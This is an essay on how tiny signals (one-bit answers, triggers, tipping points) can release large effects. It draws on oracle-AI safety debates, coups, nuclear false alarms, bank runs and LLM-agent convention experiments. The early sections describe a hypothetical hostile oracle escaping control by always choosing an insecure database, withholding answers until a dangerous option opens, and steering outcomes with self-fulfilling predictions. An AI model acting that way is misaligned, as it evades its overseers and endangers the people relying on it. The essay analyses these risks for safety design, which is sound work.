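Fischer considers a task with many acceptable answers. Some are dangerous because the oracle has designed them to serve a purpose of its own, but he assumes that these are far rarer than the others, since an answer that secretly serves a second goal is hard to find. The operators then pick a random function that gives every possible answer a number from 1 to *m*, and they accept an answer only if it also has one particular number.

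Suppose there are a trillion acceptable answers, a thousand of which are dangerous, and *m* is a billion. About a thousand acceptable answers will meet the condition. The chance that any dangerous answer meets it is at most 1,000 divided by a billion, or one in a million. The chance that no acceptable answer meets it is at most one in a thousand. The operators only need to check that the answer does the job and has the right number, so they don't need to recognize a dangerous answer.

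Fischer acknowledged that he did not know how to choose *m* in practice. He also warned against lowering it whenever the oracle fails to answer, because a deceptive oracle could withhold answers until a dangerous one became possible. His assumption also fails for very ambitious requests. If someone orders 10³⁰ paperclips, most ways of filling the order are disastrous even without a hidden purpose.

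The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thought the proposal guarded against the wrong danger. In his story, the operators ask the oracle dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer, study every plan and find no trace of sabotage. They run one, and the next day strangers are downloading a copy of the oracle from the internet, because none of the plans included setting a password on the databases. The oracle had not arranged this, but it had no reason to prevent it. There are far more ways for a computer system to be insecure than secure, so a plan that ignores security will usually leave the system insecure.

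Fischer replied that the operators could avoid this leak by keeping the oracle's machine off the internet. More generally, he thought accidents and human hackers were much easier to defend against than a superintelligent adversary, so removing the adversary would be a large gain. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. He added that when insecure options are so common, even slight hostile selection could do great harm.

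He then supposed that the oracle does have a hostile aim and can exert exactly one bit of influence without anyone noticing. Its plan needs a database, and MongoDB and PostgreSQL, both respectable, would work equally well. By Gwern's account, MongoDB shipped with default login details, a mistake that PostgreSQL's developers had fixed in the 1990s. The oracle always chooses MongoDB and truthfully explains its advantages. In this scenario, the operators approve the plan, and that one binary choice raises the chance of escape from zero to nearly 100%.

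Another participant objected that this is an important bit, not a random one. If Fischer's filter leaves two acceptable answers, the oracle may pick either complete plan, but it may not choose a detail to change within one. If a plan contains 1,000 yes-or-no details, an oracle that can choose which one to flip has 1,000 possible messages, or about 10 bits. Gwern's oracle has only one bit if somebody else has already narrowed the options to two plans that differ in their database.

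The objection is correct about the size of the choice, but Gwern's worry about common flaws still applies. If a fraction *q* of acceptable plans is insecure, a randomly drawn plan is insecure with probability *q*. A hostile oracle that can choose between two randomly drawn plans fails to find an insecure one only if both are secure, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)².

| Share of acceptable plans that are insecure | One plan drawn at random | Hostile choice between two random plans | Hostile choice among all acceptable plans |
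|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion | certain |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | certain |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | certain |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | certain |

An oracle that chooses between two random plans can at most double the probability of any flaw. This limit gives excellent protection against the rare, carefully designed answers that Fischer had in mind, but poor protection against common flaws. If half of all plans have a flaw, the oracle can raise its probability from 50% to 75%. No flaw can increase by more than these 25 percentage points, because the increase for a flaw with probability *q* is at most *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than ¼. The oracle can have a larger effect with the same single bit if it answers the question "which database?" A coin flip would pick the insecure database half the time, while the oracle can pick it every time, an increase of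 50 percentage points.

### Who sets the menu

Gwern and his critic were describing different sets of plans. In Fischer's scheme, a lottery selects the plans, so a hostile oracle cannot choose them, and the two plans will differ in the detail it cares about only by luck. In Gwern's example, the two plans differ in the detail that decides whether the oracle escapes. The harm a yes or no can do depends on who or what selected the plans and how much they differ.

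People who ask an oracle a yes-or-no question choose the options it selects between. Suppose the town has four flood plans, which would end up costing $1 million, $1.2 million, $3 million and $500 million. If the mayor asks whether to use the first or the second and always follows the answer, the answer can change the cost by $200,000. If she asks about the first and the fourth, it can change the cost by $499 million. The oracle sends one bit in both cases, and the mayor sets the stakes when she chooses the question. The same is true of Armstrong and O'Rourke's stock-picking oracle, whose owners list the companies and decide how much money to bet.

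The mayor can set the stakes without knowing what they are. She may believe that the fourth plan would cost about the same as the first, just as Gwern's operators saw two interchangeable databases. A cautious questioner can examine each option as if an enemy had chosen it, and drop the question if either would be unacceptable. If both options really are acceptable, the worst answer can do no more harm than the difference between them. However, this check depends on the examiner spotting the problem, and Gwern's operators read the MongoDB plan and still approved it.

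It also matters whether the oracle helped write the options. If it drafts two plans of a million words each and then uses one bit to indicate which to use, it has already sent about 96 million bits in the drafts. Limiting the final answer to a yes or no does not restrict what the drafts contain.

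## A bit that acts as a trigger

A trigger is a signal that starts a process whose energy, resources and design were already in place. One message starts the process and the other leaves things as they are, whereas the pointsman's train keeps moving whichever way he sets the rails.

### Stored energy, threshold and release

The German physician and physicist Robert Mayer described triggers in an 1876 essay, *Ueber Auslösung* ("On Release"), which Lucas Pires Ramos translated into Portuguese as *Sobre a Deflagração* (2023). Mayer observed that many natural processes begin only when something sets them off. Hydrogen and oxygen can stay mixed until a spark ignites them. Sugar dissolved in water does not ferment until someone adds a little yeast. As a boy, Mayer spent free afternoons at a sawmill, pressing a lever that opened the sluice gate and started the machinery.

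The sawmill has all the parts of a trigger. The pond stores energy because its water stands higher than the wheel. The gate holds the water back, and the force needed to move it is the threshold. The boy's push on the lever is the signal. It has no effect unless it is strong enough to move the gate, but once the gate has moved, the water runs without his help.

If the pond holds 1,000 cubic metres of water that will fall three metres on average, it stores about 29 million joules. Pressing the lever takes perhaps 50. A pond with ten times the area and the same depth would put the same pressure on the gate, so the same push would release 290 million joules. For a signal of strength *x*, a threshold θ and a store *S*,

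effect = 0 if *x* < θ, and *S* if *x* ≥ θ.

The signal's strength determines only whether the release happens. The size of the effect is *S*, which somebody can change by filling or draining the pond without touching the lever.

In 1842 Mayer argued that a cause is equal to its effect, meaning that a given amount of motion produces a fixed amount of heat. In a release, he later wrote, cause and effect have no quantitative relation, and the cause is usually tiny. He did not think this broke his earlier rule, because "cause" can mean either the energy that turns into the effect or the push that starts the release.

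He then concluded that releases lie outside mathematics altogether, which was too strong. The effect can't be calculated from the push alone, but anyone who has measured the pond can calculate it before the gate opens. Similarly, to estimate what a one-bit message will release, we have to start from what is connected to it.

A century later, the mathematician Howard Resnikoff suggested in *Remarks on Information, Energy, and Economics* (1982) that people treat incoming energy as information when it is much smaller than the energy the receiver is already exchanging internally, and usually as an action otherwise. Ordinary daylight carries information to the eye, but much stronger light damages it. One of his examples is a pilot, whose body runs on about 140 watts, guiding an airliner that needs about 50,000 horsepower, over a quarter of a million times as much. A push that would knock over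 a small child is only a signal to a sawmill, because the comparison depends on the receiver's own energy.

### Switches and dials

If someone asks why the saw started, "the boy pressed the lever" and "a millwright connected the lever to the gate" are both good answers. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), the philosopher Fred Dretske calls the first kind of cause a triggering cause, which is an event that the effect regularly follows. He calls the second a structuring cause, which is whatever made the triggering cause able to produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

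When a "yes" from an oracle starts a machine, the answer is the triggering cause, which explains why the machine started at that moment. The people who wired the machine to the answer supplied the structuring cause, which explains why the answer started that machine rather than something else. Most of what made the answer dangerous was the wiring, so an investigator who looks only at the answer will miss it.

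Triggers also give less control than their effects might suggest. The philosopher James Woodward uses the example of a radio. The on/off switch determines whether there is sound, but only the tuning dial lets a listener choose what to hear. In *Causation in Biology* (2009), he treats this as a difference in specificity. A cause is more specific when its many different settings produce many different effects. A dial with 64 stations gives the listener a six-bit choice, while the switch gives only one bit.

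Biologists make a similar distinction between instructive and permissive causes. The presence of a single protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part, but biologists say that such a protein merely permits the process and look elsewhere for the instructions that guide it. In *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, Calcott (2017) explores whether Woodward's idea can clarify this distinction.

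A sender with one switch can therefore have a very large effect without being able to adjust it. The boy at the sawmill cannot use his one push to cut a particular plank. This limit protects against a hostile sender who needs a precise result, but not against one who wants the prepared process to run.

### Two songs on the radio

By April 1974, Portugal had been a dictatorship for 48 years and had been fighting wars in its African colonies since 1961. The Armed Forces Movement, a group of mostly junior officers, was planning a coup. On 16 March, a regiment from Caldas da Rainha had set out for Lisbon on its own, but the attempt failed. In the next attempt, units in many places had to move at the same time, without messages that would give them away.

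The officers prepared nearly everything in advance. According to Município de Valença's *O Cravo que resiste* (2024), an exhibition text, Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho handed out the final instructions on 23 April, in sealed envelopes hidden inside copies of a newspaper. The instructions included a starting time of 3 a.m. on 25 April, some changes to the units' existing missions, and a password with its reply. Carvalho also supplied radio receivers to units without suitable ones. Câmara Municipal de Lisboa's *25 lugares de abril* (2020) records that soldiers from the army's signals school secretly laid a telephone line to the command post.

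The organisers still had to let everyone know that the operation was on. At 22:55 on 24 April, a Lisbon station played "E Depois do Adeus", Portugal's entry in that year's Eurovision Song Contest. At 00:20 Rádio Renascença, which reached the whole country, broadcast José Afonso's "Grândola, Vila Morena".

Accounts differ slightly on what the first song meant. Museu do Aljube's *April 25, 1974* describes it as the password for the troops to leave. *Catálogo da Exposição Bibliográfica 50 anos de Abril*, from the Coimbra research centre CES, describes it as the signal to prepare and stand ready. The second description fits the timetable better, because the departure times the city council gives for Lisbon units leaving their barracks are about three in the morning. The sources agree more closely on the second song. *O 25 de Abril de 1974 em Portugal e no Mundo* says it confirmed an operation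 that had been in preparation for months.

The planners took care that the signal would not go out by accident. Two members of the programme's team, Carlos Albino and Manuel Tomás, arranged the details while pretending to pray in a church. They had an announcer record the first verse of "Grândola" among other texts, without telling him why, so that the broadcast would be on time. They also had to get it past the station's own censor and an official one. Carvalho had first wanted a different song by Afonso, but the regime had banned it, so playing it would have aroused suspicion.

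The song alone could not start a coup. Afonso had sung "Grândola" to an enthusiastic Lisbon audience on 29 March, with government agents watching, and no troops moved. Nor did the broadcast carry much information to the conspirators. An officer who was already 90% sure that he would hear it received only about 0.15 bits when it came. It was enough to start a series of operations across the capital, and the units reported each success to the command post:

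| Time of report, 25 April | Force | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| 03:15 | about 100 soldiers from a firing range | the national radio station |
| 03:32 | a commando group | Rádio Clube Português, which then broadcast the movement's statements |
| 03:59 | about 100 soldiers from the Military Administration School | the television studios |
| 04:25 | about 200 soldiers from the Infantry School | Lisbon airport |
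| 04:30 | about 100 soldiers from a rifle battalion | the headquarters of the Lisbon military region |
| 06:10 | about 220 soldiers from the Cavalry School | the square with the army and navy ministries, and the central bank |

A coup is less automatic than a sluice, and after sunrise much depended on people who had received no envelope. The regime ordered a frigate in the river to fire on the rebels in the square, but the ship's second-in-command, Fernando Caldeira dos Santos, prevented it. Some soldiers from a loyal cavalry regiment also refused to shoot. Crowds joined the rebels in the streets through a chain reaction that needs a separate explanation. Marcelo Caetano, the prime minister, gave up power at about 6:30 p.m. The political police killed four people when they fired on a crowd outside their headquarters.

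The broadcast explains the coordinated start much better than it explains the result. Without it, the officers might have tried again another night, as they did after their failure in March. The expected effect of playing the song was therefore smaller than the difference between dictatorship and democracy.

### The Verlaine lines

The BBC used a similar method during the Second World War. Its French service read out "personal messages", such as "Jean has a long moustache", which had a prearranged meaning for some resistance group and none for anyone else. On 1 June 1944 it broadcast more than 200 of them, including the opening of Paul Verlaine's poem "Chanson d'automne". It broadcast the next lines late on 5 June, a few hours before the Allied landings in Normandy.

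The lines from the poem were for one network, codenamed Ventriloquist, which Philippe de Vomécourt ran in central France. The first part put its members on standby, and the second was the order to begin sabotaging railways. Other networks listened for their own phrases, though popular accounts often describe the poem as the call to arms for the whole French Resistance.

German intelligence had learned that the poem was connected with the invasion. When its listeners heard the second part, the Fifteenth Army, near Calais, went on alert. The Seventh Army in Normandy, which most needed a warning, had no response ready and did not go on alert.

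### When only one answer can be undone

Once the message "now" has triggered the release of water from a pond, the release cannot be undone, but after "not yet" the receiver can still release the water later. The timing of the message therefore matters as well as its content.

Take a town that can blow up a levee to divert a flood onto farmland. Doing so costs 20, and a flood in the town would cost 100. The chance of a flood is 30%, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 30, and blowing up the levee at once is better. But in an hour a river gauge will settle whether the flood is coming. If one real flood in ten arrives before the reading, waiting has an expected loss of

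0.3 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100) = 8.4.

An adviser who says "now" an hour early therefore raises the town's average loss by 11.6, even though "now" would be the right answer if the town could never ask again. Waiting is worthwhile unless more than about 58% of floods would arrive before the reading.

Repetition makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a system outputs a yes or no each day on whether to release something, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a mistaken yes. Over a year, the chance of at least one mistaken release is about 31%, and a later answer can't reverse a release. The next day's answer corrects a mistaken no, unless the release was needed that day, in which case the mistake can also be disastrous.

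An armed trigger also gives its holder more choices than a single answer does. Someone who can fire it on any one of 365 days, or never, has 366 options, or about 8.5 bits. A hostile sender who can choose the date can wait until the pond is full. Christiano closed this timing leak by making his filter report at a fixed minute.

### False alarms

Mayer thought people took a dangerous pleasure in setting off large effects by small means. He wrote that if anyone could blow up the Earth like a vessel packed with dynamite, somebody would always be willing to do it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to make this comparison less far-fetched. They also built warning systems that could report an attack within minutes, and these systems produced several false alarms.

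On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that the stations' sensors had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

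On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two incoming missiles and then about 200. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. A communications computer continually sent out test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. In binary, 0 and 2 differ in one bit. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the warning. The officers found that the screens at different command centres did not agree and that the sensors showed no attack.

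Both alarms set off prepared actions, but the crews could shut down their engines and the aircraft could land. A missile launch still needed a decision by the president. The procedure's designers had made the reversible steps much easier to trigger than the irreversible one.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 reached fewer people. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. It had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported the warning as a false alarm. A different report would have removed one obstacle to war, but nobody can say it would have started one, because Petrov had no power to launch anything himself and his superiors might also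 have doubted the warning.

If a machine fires automatically, the probability that a warning changes the action is 1. Officers lower that probability if they can check the warning against something else. The American officers could check the sensors directly, while Petrov had little more than his knowledge of how an attack should look.

In Hawaii on 13 January 2018, one person's decision was enough to send a statewide missile alert. During an unannounced drill, a supervisor played the state's emergency management staff a recording that included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One employee took it for a real warning, chose the live alert from a menu, and confirmed the choice when prompted. Phones across the state then displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and an instruction to take shelter.

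The Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that the software did not require a second person to approve an alert. The agency that sent the alert had a prepared message for an incoming missile but none for retracting an alert, so although a click had sent the warning, correcting it on people's phones took 38 minutes.

### Automatic alarms and human control

Some systems are now designed to act without human approval. A car with automatic emergency braking classifies what is in front of it and can brake before the driver reacts. A false alarm can cause a rear-end collision, but waiting for the driver's approval would lose the time the system is meant to save. The signal's effect is also limited, since it can only make the car brake.

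On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software, which searches security camera footage for guns, raised an alert at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, Maryland, over a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of Doritos. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal did not realize it had been cancelled and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him.

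A review protects against a false trigger only if the action waits for the result. In this case, the software's alarm reached the police through two people. The reviewers correctly judged the alarm to be false, but their correction failed because the alarm was already passing through a separate chain of people, each of whom had a prepared response to a report of a gun but none to a cancellation.

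Governments have promised to keep people in this position for nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use such weapons.

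The American commitment covers the information that reaches the president, while the statement with China covers only the decision itself. The narrower wording would allow an AI system to issue the warning on which a leader acts. A president who had only a few minutes to respond and no way to check the warning would still make the decision, but the probability that the AI's "yes" changes the action could be close to 1.

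## Small pushes near a tipping point

A small push can have a large and lasting effect on a system that is close to a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the system moves by itself to a different lasting state. This can happen even if nobody has prepared the system, whereas someone has to build a trigger and decide in advance what it will release.

### A model with two stable states

The simplest model of tipping describes a system by a single number *x*, which changes at the rate

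dx/dt = x − x³ + h.

Here *h* is an outside pressure that changes slowly or not at all. Suppose first that *h* is zero. If *x* is 0.5, the rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so *x* rises toward 1, where the rate is zero. If *x* is −0.5, *x* falls toward −1 in the same way. The system therefore has two stable states, at −1 and 1, separated by a boundary at 0. A sudden push can move the system from the lower state to the upper one only if it raises *x* by more than 1.

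A positive pressure brings the lower state and the boundary closer together:

| Pressure *h* | Lower state | Boundary | Upper state | Push needed to go up | Push needed to go back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 1.68 |

At a pressure of 0.38, a push of 0.10 fades away and *x* returns to −0.63. A push of 0.11 takes *x* just past the boundary, and *x* then climbs to 1.15. When the pressure reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, the lower state and the boundary merge. At any higher pressure, *x* rises without a push.

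The push can end as soon as *x* has crossed the boundary, because the system then moves to the upper state by itself and stays there. Removing the pressure doesn't bring it back either, because if *h* returns to zero, *x* settles at 1, which is also stable. The pressure would have to fall below −0.385 before the system dropped back without a push. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

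The effect of the push depends on what the pressure would have done next. If the pressure was about to pass 0.385 anyway, the push only makes the system tip earlier, but if it was about to fall back to zero, the push makes a permanent difference.

### Granovetter's crowd

Groups of people can tip in the same way. On the day of the Portuguese coup, each person who went out into the streets of Lisbon made it a little safer for the next. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models this process using a possible riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they hope to gain and how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as the crowd grows.

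Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

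The altered crowd is on the edge of a riot. If any one of the 99 bystanders joined in for any reason, even because of a single persuasive word, there would be two rioters. Both people with threshold 2 would then follow, and the riot would grow until all 100 people had joined.

Let F(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *r*. If a share *r* is rioting now, a share F(*r*) will be rioting in the next round, and the riot stops growing when F(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation, a measure of spread, increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25.

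As the standard deviation approaches the value at which this jump occurs, the riot behaves like the two-state model. When the standard deviation is 10, the riot stalls at about one person and would need about 14 to keep growing by itself. When it is 12, the riot stalls at about four people and needs only about nine.

Granovetter showed that an unbroken row of thresholds is an unusual and fragile arrangement. If crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, about half of them end with one rioter or none. He also simulated crowds in which people pay more attention to friends than to strangers. The most common result for the original crowd was a single rioter, and the altered crowd rarely produced more than five to ten. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small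 changes in the make-up of the group. The large effect of a single threshold therefore depends on an idealized crowd whose members follow their thresholds exactly.

### Bank runs and public messages

A rioter reacts to what others have already done, but people may also act on what they expect others to do. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs among the cases to which the economist Thomas Schelling applied his own version of the threshold model. His main finding was that the same group can end up in any of several stable outcomes.

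In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how this can happen to a sound bank. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1,000, and the bank has lent out all $100,000. The loans will bring in $120,000 in a year, but if the bank sells them today it gets only 80% of what it lent. Depositors can withdraw their $1,000 at any time until the money runs out. Those who wait a year share whatever the remaining loans bring in.

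If only ten people need their money today, the bank raises $10,000 by selling loans that cost it $12,500. The remaining loans bring in $105,000, or about $1,167 for each of the 90 people who waited, so they were right to wait. But if everyone comes today, the bank can raise only $80,000, and the last 20 people in the queue get nothing. The boundary is at 40 withdrawals. If more people withdraw, those who wait get less than $1,000, so anyone who expects this should join the queue.

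Now a newspaper falsely reports that the bank is about to fail. A depositor who knows the report is false still has to consider how many others will believe it, or will expect others to believe it. If she thinks it will lead at least 31 people to withdraw, in addition to the ten who needed their money anyway, she should withdraw too. The false report can therefore cause the bank to fail. If it does, the depositors as a group receive $80,000 instead of $115,000, so the realised difference between publishing and not publishing is $35,000.

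A short message can be a large push. The newspaper's false report reached all 100 depositors at once, and each knew that the others had seen it too. If the editor had told only one depositor the same thing, the bank would have survived.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, also economists, calculated in 2002 how much this shared knowledge matters. In their model, each investor wants to estimate some value correctly but also wants to be close to the average of everyone else's estimates. Each sees one private signal and one public signal. If the two are equally accurate and investors care only about being correct, they give each signal a weight of 50%. If they put a weight *r* on matching the others, the weight of the public signal rises to 1/(2 − *r*), even though it is no more accurate than the private one. That is 67% when *r* is 0.5 and 91% when *r* is 0.9.

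Morris and Shin had also found a limit to the power of rumours in a 1998 model of currency attacks. When everyone has the same information, two self-fulfilling outcomes can exist. Slight differences in what people privately know can leave only one outcome for each state of the economy, so that a strong currency survives and a weak one falls. A sufficiently precise public signal can bring back both outcomes, because everyone knows that the others have seen it too.

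Governments protect banks by reducing what depositors stand to lose. If the state guarantees every deposit, a depositor has no reason to care how many others withdraw, so the false report loses most of its effect.

### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency. At 1:07 p.m. New York time, they posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. Within about three minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1%, cutting their market value by about $136 billion. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

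For a trader deciding only whether to sell, the tweet worked as a yes-or-no message. Automated trading programs probably sped up the fall, since some scan the news and others react to falling prices. But the $136 billion figure overstates the damage. It applies the lower price to every share, including the great majority that nobody sold, and the people who sold too cheaply lost about as much as the buyers gained. The hackers could have made money by betting on the fall in advance.

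The market fell a long way but did not pass a tipping point. Share prices depended on whether someone had attacked the White House, and reporters outside could see that nobody had. Once traders knew this, they had no reason to keep prices low. A bank run is harder to reverse, because by the time depositors have emptied the bank, it has sold its loans at a loss.

### Answers that make themselves true

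An oracle can have this kind of effect without lying. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an oracle that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people see a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

If the oracle predicts 7.8 instead, the profit rises to 8.88. The prediction and the result agree only at 10.5, which is 75% more than the company would have earned without a prediction. An oracle that tries to make correct public predictions would therefore predict 10.5.

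In this simulation, each company has only one self-consistent prediction, because raising the prediction by a dollar adds only 60 cents to the profit. If people react more strongly, there can be several. Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would be correct, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives.

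The same can happen with a single yes or no. Suppose the bank's regulator asks an oracle whether the bank will survive the week, then publishes the answer, and every depositor believes it. If the answer is "yes", only the ten who need their money withdraw, and the bank survives. If it is "no", everyone withdraws and the bank fails. The expected difference is $35,000, so the oracle's steering gain is $17,500. Checking a hostile oracle's record would not expose it, because either answer would have come true.

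Even an oracle with no hostile aim could favour the worse answer. Rubi and Johannes worry that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to choose predictions that make the world more predictable. For example, a bank that has closed is easier to forecast than one still in business.

Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions to ask a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They recommend questions where announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. For example, a forecast does not change whether it will rain tomorrow, but a prediction that a bank will fail may change whether it does.

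Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, makes it safer to ask about people's behaviour. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later scores it automatically against what happened. The oracle receives a reward only in these cases, so it learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the company in the example, it predicts 6. When people read that answer, as they usually do, the company earns 7.8, 30% more than predicted. The designers accept this error in exchange for removing the oracle's incentive to influence readers.

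This protection can fail when there is more than one oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for people reading the other's. The two can then settle on the same self-fulfilling forecast.

### Committed minorities

Social conventions are also self-fulfilling, because people gain by following a convention as long as most others do. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many determined people it takes to overturn a convention. They divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each proposed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every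 group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who always proposed the same alternative name.

In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the total, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups of the same size, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

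Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and the researchers warn that 25% is not universal. In their model, people with longer memories are harder to tip. The confederates repeated their message in every round, so each sent far more than one bit. The experiment is closer to a yes-or-no decision on whether to add one more activist than to a single yes-or-no answer from an oracle.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli later ran similar experiments with groups of 24 or 48 AI agents, all copies of the same language model, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). In the tests of committed minorities, pairs of agents chose between two letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last few rounds. Groups that started without a convention tended to settle on one letter more often than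 the other, and that letter was usually harder to overturn.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed against the favoured letter | Committed agents needed against the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the figures vary too much to support a general rule even for them. One persistent agent overturned a convention among 48 copies of Llama 3, while Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside push. Testing an agent alone would not have predicted this, because Llama 3.1 agents showed no clear preference on their first move, yet all 40 groups settled on the same letter.

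The position of the committed agents matters as well as their number. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents using response probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models. Each agent could interact only with its neighbours in a network. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had many connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they held random positions and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. In some cases 32 or fewer committed agents were enough, while seven cases required the entire population.

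Other experiments tested whether the change lasts after the pressure ends. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in their group and asked them to choose between two positions. They used nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. Let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first position closely follows

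P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)],

where β is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own bias. As in the equation for *x*, two stable states exist only when the bias is weak enough. Conformity must also be strong enough. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions.

In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents who were choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The group changed sides and stayed there after the 35 had left, although none of its members remembered earlier rounds. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group returned to its original position even after the researchers had added and removed 225 such agents. Adding 35 agents to a group of 50 is a large push, although the abstract describes tipping by "small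 numbers of adversarial agents".

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same kind of persistence. The researchers gradually raised the share of permanent believers in a simulated population, then lowered it to zero. The belief took considerable pressure to spread, but once everyone held it, everyone kept it even after the permanent believers were gone.

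### Finding the threshold

A small push has a large effect only when the system is close to its threshold. Suppose the two-state system is in its lower state, and *h* is equally likely to have any value between −0.385 and 0.385. A push of 0.11 then moves the system to the upper state less than 1% of the time, and a push half as large does so only about a quarter as often. If the upper state is worth $1 million more than the lower one, the larger push raises the expected value by about $7,000 when the sender doesn't know *h*. If the sender knows that *h* is 0.38, the same push raises it by $1 million.

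A sender could try to detect how close a system is to a tipping point from how slowly it recovers. In the model, a small disturbance of the lower state shrinks by half in about 0.35 units of time at zero pressure, and in about 3.6 units at a pressure of 0.38. This effect, called critical slowing down, also makes successive measurements of the system more alike. *Human Values Matter* (2026) uses this similarity to judge whether simulated societies of AI agents are moving towards collapse. In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues brought laboratory yeast populations closer to collapse and observed that their fluctuations became slower and larger.

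The method needs a long record and conditions that change slowly. A crowd that gathers only once leaves no such record. A system can also recover slowly for reasons unrelated to a tipping point.

Another approach is to measure how individuals respond and calculate the threshold from that. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a group can predict its tipping point in controlled experiments. The measurement is easier with AI agents because a researcher can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times. De Marzo and colleagues predicted tipping points from the measured values of β and *h*, and their predictions were close to the observed values on average.

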